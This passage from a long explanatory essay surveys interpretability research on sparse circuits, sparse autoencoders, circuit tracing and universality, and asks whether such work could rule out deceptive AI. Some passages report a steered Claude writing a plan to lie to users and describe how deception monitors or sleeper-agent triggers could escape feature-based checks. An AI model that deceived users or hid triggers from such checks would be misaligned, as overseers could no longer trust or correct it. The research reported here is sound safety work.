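By 2025 Nanda had given up on the kind of explanation that could support a guarantee. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled hoping that researchers might come to understand everything important in a model. That hope came partly from his study of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. By examining its parameters, he discovered that it used an unexpectedly elegant method based on waves.

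He still thought the attempt had been worth making, but said that full understanding "hasn't really panned out" because large models had turned out to be too messy. He did not expect anyone to be able to rule out deception by explaining so much of a model that the unexplained part was too small to contain it, which is the inference Greenblatt's standard was meant to support. He did not expect any other method to provide a guarantee either, and compared the task to guaranteeing that a particular human will never betray you.

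Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal". He did not conclude that people should leave the field, but his team at Google DeepMind turned to more practical uses. His judgement carries weight because he had defended the ambitious programme against Greenblatt and Shlegeris less than two years earlier. But it is a forecast about a young field, and others, including Amodei, were more hopeful.

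### Models trained to be readable

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Leo Gao, who had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2023, argued for continuing to pursue full understanding. Gao compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead the programmer, and full understanding to using a proper debugger and seeing at once which assumptions were wrong. He also argued that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future AI may differ greatly from today's.

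Gao accepted that full understanding might be impossible. He reported that every existing method scored "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers could devise. He thought this was useful because tests that the field can't yet pass give it a way to measure progress. His next goal was a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, from which researchers could then learn how to make an interpretable GPT-2.

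His optimism came partly from an experiment the month before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest parameters, or weights, in each part of the network to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

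The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

The simplest circuit closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark, single or double. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another records which mark opened it. An attention head later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its main components have 41 connections in total, so the explanation leaves out most of their links to the rest of the model.

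A second circuit determines whether a list of numbers should end in one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The team realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. They could also make the model fail on a simple list by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment above it. As in the GPT-2 study of repeated names, knowing the circuit let the team predict the model's mistakes, although only for one narrow behaviour.

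OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) described the company's work on sparse models as "a very ambitious bet" and said that large parts of even these models remained unexplained. The team explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took roughly a researcher-day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. The team concluded that nobody could use the method to interpret a frontier model fully, or to train an interpretable one. They linked a sparse model to a dense one and changed the dense model's choice of quotation mark by editing the sparse model, but called this result preliminary.

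When Gao announced the results online, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to circuits for a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. The paper leaves this open and acknowledges that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

One reader of Gao's December essay thought the goal was unattainable because a model contains more detail about the world than any human can hold. Looking up only the details relevant to a question wouldn't solve this, the reader argued, since a perfect answer also has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. If Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable, the reader saw little difference between that goal and the practical approach. Another reader defended the distinction, arguing that a deeper understanding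 might be harder for a model to evade than a partial detector, and that developers could use that understanding to fix the cause of a problem.

### Tests of the sparse circuits in 2026

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But some of the circuits did not match what the model was doing. In one task, the model had to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he", or with "she" after a female name. Drori changed the right answers to nonsense, "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, with about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the real task. Casper had warned in 2023 that researchers can create an ability by choosing what to delete, and this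 looks like an example.

Another task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". The two names in the sentences used for the search always had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits got almost all of those cases wrong. They explained the model's behaviour on the original sentences but would have misled anyone who relied on them to explain new ones.

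Drori blamed the search method, not sparse training. Drori had also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao's team used averages. Averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic has used on much larger models, may have a related fault. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, also from 2026, tested them on a toy model whose workings were known in advance and found that they could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs.

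*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026) is the closest thing so far to Greenblatt's test of random parts. The researchers sampled nonzero weights at random from the neuron layers of four small models. For each weight, an AI wrote a short rule describing when that weight matters. For example, one weight in a story model matters around words like "called" and "shouted". The researchers then deleted each weight and restored it only where its rule applied. For a rule to pass, this had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to hold up on ten fresh samples of text.

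| Model | Sampled weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This is an easier test than Greenblatt's. A rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight contributes, 75% of the loss is a much lower threshold than 90% of the optimisation, and nobody had to combine the rules into an account of the model. The test is also somewhat unfair to the dense models, because superposition makes single weights a poor choice of parts, and Greenblatt would have accepted any other way of dividing the models. Still, models of GPT-4's generation are dense or closely related to dense models, and in Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, the researchers found a reliable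 rule for about one in 250 of the weights they sampled.

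## Sparse autoencoders and the attempt to list features in larger models

Training new models to be readable doesn't help researchers interpret existing ones. For those, researchers have to identify which directions in the activations are features after training, as Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2022. From 2023 the main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Nine months after Segerie called enumerative safety doomed, Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to list millions of features in a commercial model.

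### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder's encoder takes in a layer's activations and calculates a strength for every feature on the list. Most of these strengths are zero for any given text. Each feature also has a direction, which is a fixed pattern across the neurons. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results to approximate the original activations. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, a person or an AI reads the texts that activate a feature and tries to work out what it represents.

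Let x stand for the activations, fᵢ for the strength of feature i, and dᵢ for its direction, scaled to length 1:

- Encoder: fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)
- Decoder: x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Training adjusts w, c, d and b to minimise the average loss, which has two parts. The first is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, with a weight, λ, that researchers choose. This penalty favours using few features. It applies to total strength rather than the number of active features because training works by small adjustments, and that number changes only in jumps.

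Suppose a layer has two neurons and the list has three features: French, with direction (1, 0), chess, with direction (0, 1), and cookery, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A text produces the activations (3, 4). With λ = 1 and b = 0, the autoencoder could describe them in several ways:

| Description | Rebuilt activations | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French 3, chess 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
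| Cookery 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Cookery 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| No features | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The first two descriptions both rebuild the activations with no error, but the single feature has a lower penalty. An autoencoder can therefore recover three features from two neurons. This relies on features being rare, because a French text about chess could produce the same activations, and "cookery" would then be wrong. The third description is slightly inaccurate but has the lowest loss, because understating a feature reduces the penalty. Researchers call this shrinkage, and some later designs use a different penalty to reduce it.

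### 4,096 features from 512 neurons

On October 4, 2023, seven weeks after Segerie's essay, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (a monosemantic unit has a single meaning). The paper applied the method to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons.

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, researchers had tried to train models without superposition, but found that neurons could still respond to unrelated things. They explained this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and texts that each contain one of four equally common features. Each feature predicts a different next word. If the neuron turns on for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two features, the model always guesses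 between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, even without superposition.

The team then trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the layer's activations. They concentrated on one with 4,096 features, or eight per neuron. Of these, 168 never activated in 100 million examples, and another 292 activated so rarely that the team left them out of the analysis.

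One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The team found no equivalent neuron. When they held the feature at its maximum while the model was continuing a list of numbers, the model switched to Arabic script. But the feature sometimes did not activate on the Arabic prefix meaning "the", and a second feature activated in exactly those places. Someone monitoring a single feature for signs of deception could miss cases in the same way.

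The team had chosen that example because it was easy to analyse, so they also rated randomly chosen features. One team member scored 412 samples without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. Each sample covered one range of activation strength, so a feature couldn't score well on its strongest examples alone. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable and 0 meant the rater could not form a hypothesis. Anthropic's Claude also explained the features, much as GPT-4 had explained GPT-2's neurons. In one test, Claude used an explanation to judge whether a feature or neuron would make a given word more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

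An autoencoder might find patterns in the text that the model doesn't use. To check this, the team shuffled the model's parameters and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the team could make little sense of the rest. Training had therefore given the original model structure that the text alone doesn't explain.

When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. With 131,072 features, it kept 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these percentages, because each further gain probably requires more features than the last. Greenblatt made a similar point about the last few percent of the loss. The percentages measure how well the autoencoder copies the layer, not how well anyone understands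 the features. A stricter test would rebuild the activations from the written explanations, as OpenAI had done for single neurons. Bricken's team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on one text of 4,096 tokens.

A group outside the large AI companies had reached similar results a few weeks earlier. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied multi-layer models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored explanations using OpenAI's method and found their features much easier to explain than neurons or the directions found by older statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores were also modest in absolute terms, with the first five features on one list scoring between −0.11 and 0.57. The group hoped that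 the technique would be a step towards enumerative safety.

Extending the method to the largest models looked expensive. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 times as many features would have a million features, each with 10,000 numbers in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, or 20 billion numbers in total. Bricken and colleagues thought that training such an autoencoder might cost more than training the model itself. They were still optimistic because much of the remaining work now looked like engineering, which AI companies are good at.

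### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

On May 21, 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model, which was then in public use. The team trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of the model. They called many of the features dead because they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

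| Features on the list | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many features represented ideas rather than particular words. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. Another responded to many kinds of mistakes in code but not to spelling mistakes in English. As in the one-layer model, randomly chosen features were much easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

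The researchers then turned features up or down while Claude was running, a technique called steering. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Claude wrote a plan to lie to the user when they set a secrecy feature to five times its maximum. They also asked Claude to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do. Claude normally claimed it had forgotten, but when they strengthened a feature for inner conflict, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Strengthening a feature for openness and honesty also made Claude answer truthfully.

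These experiments show that the features can affect what the model does, which OpenAI's explanations of neurons had mostly failed to show. The experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary use, since the team often set features far beyond their natural range. Steering also doesn't require a complete explanation. The team changed one feature in the reconstruction and then added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture, so up to a third of the variance passed through unexplained.

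Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, manipulation, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned readers not to infer much from them. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying. When they asked Claude about itself, features for destructive AI and for ghosts became active, but a feature for harmful AI might also be active when Claude explains that its training was meant to make it harmless. To tell why a feature was active, researchers would again need the circuits as well as the list of features. Templeton and colleagues said their work did not show that any of the features were useful for safety.

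### What the lists left out

Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even on the longest list. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mainly on how common it was. A concept had about an even chance of having one if it appeared once in every N tokens, where N was the number of live features on the list. For the longest list, N was roughly 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a list of about a billion live features to have the same chance. This is a serious gap for a safety check, because a secret trigger like a sleeper agent's could be much rarer than a London borough.

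The reconstruction may still contain a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State could together represent New York City. Someone searching the list of features for New York City would not find it, and a search for a dangerous plan could fail in the same way.

Longer lists also divide the same concepts more finely. The shortest list for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two and the longest had eleven. In the one-layer model, a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three when the list grew from 512 to 4,096 features. One of the three responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not thought to look for. Finding such unexpected distinctions is an advantage of listing features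 over searching for known ones. But if features keep splitting, there may be no correct number of them, and the list may never be complete.

Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has and did not know how they would recognise a complete list. They thought they were probably "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms. At ten words each, descriptions of the 12 million live features they had found would fill 240,000 pages, more than Greenblatt's lowest estimate for an entire model with a trillion parameters.

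The results still weakened the argument that superposition makes the search for features intractable. The training process found millions of directions, and the ones researchers sampled were mostly easier to understand than neurons. Segerie became more optimistic partly for this reason. But the sceptics had also argued that a search can't be guaranteed to find every feature and that a list wouldn't show which features are dangerous, and the work on Claude 3 Sonnet supports both objections.

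### Google DeepMind's negative results

Scaling up sparse autoencoders had been one of two main goals for the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By 2025 the team wanted to know whether the method could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a practical task, detecting whether a user's request is harmful even when the user tries to disguise it with a jailbreak.

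They compared two kinds of classifier on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples and uses a layer's activations directly. The other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the second kind to work better on new sorts of requests, because relying on a few meaningful concepts would make it less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained both on about 4,000 requests and tested them on others with jailbreaks that neither had seen. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question.

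The linear probe scored over 0.999 on the new requests, where the score is the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one. No single autoencoder feature could separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds of requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

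Other teams had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or wrong labels, but could not show that they were better than strong conventional methods. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising early results kept disappearing once they found a better method for comparison. The DeepMind team did find one use for the features. From an active feature for question marks, they noticed that only the harmless examples in an early dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have relied on questions to tell the examples apart. But Kantamneni and colleagues had also found such flaws with simpler tools.

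Smith and colleagues decided to make basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They thought the method had some use but was unlikely to transform the field, and that researchers had probably invested too much in it. They also doubted that a model has one true set of concepts for an autoencoder to find. Nanda said the decision rested on several failed applications and a growing number of known faults, not on this experiment alone.

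Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether a classifier works better on new data when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, which is not a claim about autoencoders. Another commenter suggested that the model might have a slightly different concept of harm, which would make a worse classifier but might be better for predicting what the model itself will do. The commenter thought predicting the model's behavior would be a fairer test.

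This is a good objection to the comparison with small sets of features, but it doesn't apply to another test the DeepMind team ran. They trained a linear probe on the full reconstruction, with every feature available, and it scored 0.048 lower on new requests than a probe on the original activations. It would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activations. The autoencoder had discarded information about harmful intent, and someone who inspected only its features would not have known.

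Linear probes are limited too, because someone has to know what to look for and supply labelled examples. When Templeton and colleagues made directions from only a handful of examples, they could not interpret them and usually could not steer Claude with them, even where features worked. Sparse autoencoders may therefore be more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones. The negative results changed less for Marks, who expected approximate interpretability to be useful if any interpretability was. But he agreed that people who had seen sparse autoencoders as a step towards enumerative safety "probably do have a big update to make".

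### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model but not how the model computes them. Each feature is usually a combination of many neurons, so tracing its causes means tracing all of those neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) proposed a way around this. A transcoder learns to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using a few features at a time. Because it can replace the layer in the analysis, researchers can follow connections from feature to feature without going through the neurons. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least about as accurate and as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

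In March 2025, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended this to whole models using cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can contribute to the output of every later layer. The team replaced all the neurons in an 18-layer model with a transcoder that had 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The team used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

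To study a prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute differs from the original, so that both give exactly the same output. They then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing that output. The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained share of behaviour by 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain.

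*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model, using 30 million features. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed Dallas features activating Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step reasoning.

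The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues added that even the successful cases, which are the ones they published, captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so a graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. The substitute model may also reach the same answer in a different way from the original, as the 2026 tests of cross-layer transcoders on a toy model demonstrated. Researchers outside Anthropic still found the method worth pursuing, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, published replications and extensions by a group that included Google DeepMind.

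An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Nobody can draw a graph for every possible prompt, so a claim about all prompts would have to come from the connections between features that stay the same across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret these connections directly, but they were often harder to interpret than the graphs because superposition also creates connections between unrelated features. The team was still able to use the connections to understand how a model adds small numbers.

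## Whether findings in one model carry over to the next

Anthropic's lists and graphs describe particular versions of Claude, and the company keeps releasing new ones. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that researchers normally train a new sparse autoencoder and label its features again for every model. The universality hypothesis holds that different networks learn the same features and circuits. If it is true, researchers can apply work on small or old models to the next release. Otherwise they have to start again with each release, and the sceptics' argument about pace becomes much stronger.

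### What overlap would save

Suppose explaining one model takes 100 researcher-years, and checking an old explanation in a new model takes a tenth as long as writing a new one. The table gives the researcher-years needed for the next model, excluding the time needed to find which features match.

| Share of old features that reappear | Next model has the same number of features | Next model has twice as many |
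|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 200 |
| 30% | 73 | 173 |
| 70% | 37 | 137 |
| 90% | 19 | 119 |
| 100% | 10 | 110 |

If models stay the same size, a high overlap in features removes most of the work of analyzing the next one. If the number of features doubles with each generation, at least half of them are new, and the second model takes longer to analyze than the first even when every old feature reappears. The work then keeps doubling with each generation. Complete overlap reduces it by 45%, which offsets slightly less than one generation of growth. Nobody knows how quickly the number of features grows between releases, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

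### The periodic table and feature families

Chris Olah and colleagues had proposed the hypothesis in 2020, in their work on circuits in image networks. If its strongest form were true, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and recognise its entries in any model. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The team also allowed that some lessons might transfer and others might not.

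Olah quoted this passage in May 2023 and thought universality was probably true to at least some extent. If so, each universal feature would give researchers a starting point for understanding future models. His evidence came mainly from image networks, many of which contain the same simple detectors for striped patterns.

Olah hoped for families of features in which each member does the same job with one variable changed. For example, an image network may detect the same shape at many angles, and the connections between these detectors follow the same pattern as the detectors. Someone who understands one member and the variable then understands the rest. He could easily imagine language models having families for prominent people or emotions. In image networks built with separate branches, related neurons tended to gather in the same branch, and a small experiment suggested a similar grouping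 in networks without branches. The sorting into branches broke down in later layers, probably because of superposition.

Families allow a weaker kind of transfer, because a new model might contain a family that researchers already understand, even if its members are different.

### One method, different parts

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found this weaker kind of transfer in networks small enough to understand almost completely. The networks learned to combine the members of a mathematical group. For example, a network received two of the 120 ways to rearrange five cards and had to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Nanda's earlier network for clock arithmetic had solved a special case of combining group members.

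Mathematicians can translate each rearrangement into a grid of numbers, or matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. Any group has several such translations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned this matrix method. They examined two network designs on seven groups, with four random starting points for each combination, and found the method in every network.

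The team trained 50 networks on the five-card problem, changing only the random seed. Most networks used two translations, typically the same pair, but some used different ones or learned more than two. A translation's simplicity didn't reliably predict whether a network would learn it. The team took this as evidence for weak universality, in which the same principles recur across networks, and against strong universality, in which the same features and circuits recur.

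Even weak universality saved a lot of labour here, because Chughtai could work out one network in detail and then use the results to automate the analysis of the others. But language is much less orderly than card shuffling, and networks may have unusually few ways to solve a problem with one exact solution. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) note in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that other researchers have found networks that use different algorithms for the same task, even among toy problems.

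### Why features match better than neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for recurring neurons under the most favourable conditions they could arrange, using five copies of GPT-2 medium with the same design and training data but different random seeds. For every neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They counted a neuron as universal if the average of these correlations was more than 0.5 higher than a baseline from random mixtures of neurons. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with about 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

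Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret and belonged to a few families. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron responded to that letter. Others tracked the previous token, the position in the text, grammar or topic. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and tend to remain universal, and that switching them off changes the model's predictions. The few neurons that recur across models are therefore useful to the model, but a catalogue of them would leave out nearly all of its neurons.

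Features recur across models more often than neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of a one-layer model from different random seeds, each with its own autoencoder. When they matched each feature in the first model with the most similar one in the second, the median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some features also resembled ones that other researchers had reported in different models, such as detectors for French and German.

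Superposition can explain the difference, because two models may have the same features but spread them over their neurons differently. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to French, chess, cookery and tax law, and a neuron in another responds equally to French, football, poetry and medicine. If the topics are independent and equally common, the two neurons have a correlation of only 0.25, even if both models represent all seven topics. Autoencoders that separate the topics let researchers match the French feature in one model with the French feature in the other.

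The 1.3% and the 0.72 come from different measures, so comparing them doesn't measure how much better features do. Comparing 0.72 with 0.46 is fairer because both figures come from the same pair of models. Features that respond to the same text can still differ in their effects. The activations of the Arabic features in the two models had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the odds of each possible next word had a correlation of only 0.23. Much of that gap came from words that were very unlikely anyway.

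### Disagreements between autoencoders

Two models' feature lists can also differ because of the autoencoders used to produce them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close match in the other autoencoder's list. The figure was 42% for a much smaller model with a quarter as many features per list. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so each list lacked patterns that the other included.

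If two lists of features for the same model have only 30% of their features in common, the same method is unlikely to find much more overlap between two different models, however similar they are, which limits what comparing them can reveal.

Part of the disagreement between runs comes from how autoencoders estimate the strength of each feature. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a slower calculation that finds the best strengths for each input separately. Agreement between runs was 17.6% higher for the features' directions and 35.9% higher for their strengths than the average of six existing designs.

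In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that there is a true set of features and that autoencoders find the most common ones first. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into numbers so that software can compare them. About 70% of the features in lists of 4,096 reappeared in all five longer lists, which had up to 131,072 features. When they trained autoencoders on different kinds of text, 26–59% of the features matched.

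If they are right, the common features are stable and most of the disagreement concerns rare ones. Paulo and Belrose's results partly fit this. The features that activated most often tended to appear in all nine of their runs, and the rarest in only one. But many unmatched features were active more often than the matched ones.

### Comparisons between larger models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared related models with up to 9 billion parameters. They paired features that responded to the same words, then measured how similarly each model arranged them. Between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, similarity reached 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs.

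However, Lan and colleagues typically kept only about 20% of the pairs. They discarded features for punctuation and pairs whose strongest examples shared no keyword, which favours agreement. The result is good evidence that part of the feature space recurs, but it provides little evidence about the rest. They called the features "weakly universal".

Ognev and colleagues trained one list of features for four models from different developers, each with around a billion parameters. The shared list captured 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate lists did. The team then froze the list and connected new models to it. For one with a substantially different architecture, the shared list did 97% as well as an autoencoder trained for that model alone. Clear labels written for one model usually described the same feature in the others, although only about 30% of the features had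 a label clear enough to test. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result using another method. When two models processed the same text, roughly 24 of the 32 most active features were the same, and this also held for a model added later.

The cost table assumes the saving that comes from reusing labels in this way. But Ognev and colleagues rewarded their system for using one model's features to rebuild another's activations. Their success shows that models can share a list of features, though each model might not produce the same list on its own. The shared features also had only moderately similar effects on the models' output, with a correlation of about 0.5. Researchers could therefore reuse many of the labels, but they might still have to trace the circuits again for each model, and safety claims depend on those circuits.

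### Whether the features that matter most are new

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that the features most likely to recur are ordinary ones, such as those for dates, brackets and French, which every large language model has to represent. Safety may depend more on what the newest model can do that earlier ones couldn't.

Chinchilla's smaller versions could not answer by letter, so nobody could have found the mechanism for doing so in them. Similarly, if the sceptics' 98% estimate for GPT-4 is right, a perfect explanation of GPT-3.5 could apply fully to GPT-4 and still omit everything that made GPT-4 more dangerous.

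The tools for comparing models can also make them look more alike than they are. Researchers often use a crosscoder, a single autoencoder trained on two models at once. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain that its training favours shared features because these reduce the error for both models. In a test on artificial data, the crosscoder learned shared features before those unique to one model. They therefore reserved part of the crosscoder's feature list for features that only one of the models could use.

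Researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and answered more truthfully when they steered it in the opposite direction. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known about beforehand.

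Both discoveries support the sceptic, since a catalogue of shared features would have missed them. They also show how universality can help, because researchers who can recognise what two models share can concentrate on the differences. The method cannot yet reliably find all of those differences, and most of the features it assigned to only one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The broad party feature appeared in all five runs, but some narrower ones, such as those for particular Chinese political positions, appeared in only two or three. The largest model in the study has 20 billion parameters, well below Chinchilla's 70 billion.

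Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic and translated it for Qwen using features the two models share. Qwen then became sycophantic in much the same way, so a finding about at least one undesirable trait carried over between models from different companies.

For a safety check, the hardest problem is telling whether two features are the same. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that apparently duplicate neurons may agree on common inputs but respond to different rare ones. Suppose a harmless feature is active on one token in 1,000. In the next model, its counterpart is active on the same tokens and also on a secret trigger that appears once in 10 million tokens. If both features are simply on or off, their correlation is about 0.99995. Researchers would almost certainly treat them as the same feature and reuse the old explanation, which doesn't mention the trigger.

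## What governments were told about reading models of GPT-4's generation

On November 3, 2023, a month after Anthropic described the features of a model with 512 neurons, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an open letter to President Biden about AI regulation. In response to the objection that AI models are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow, the firm wrote that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". It did not name the advancements, and no research published by then had resolved the issue.

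### The letter and the policy it supported

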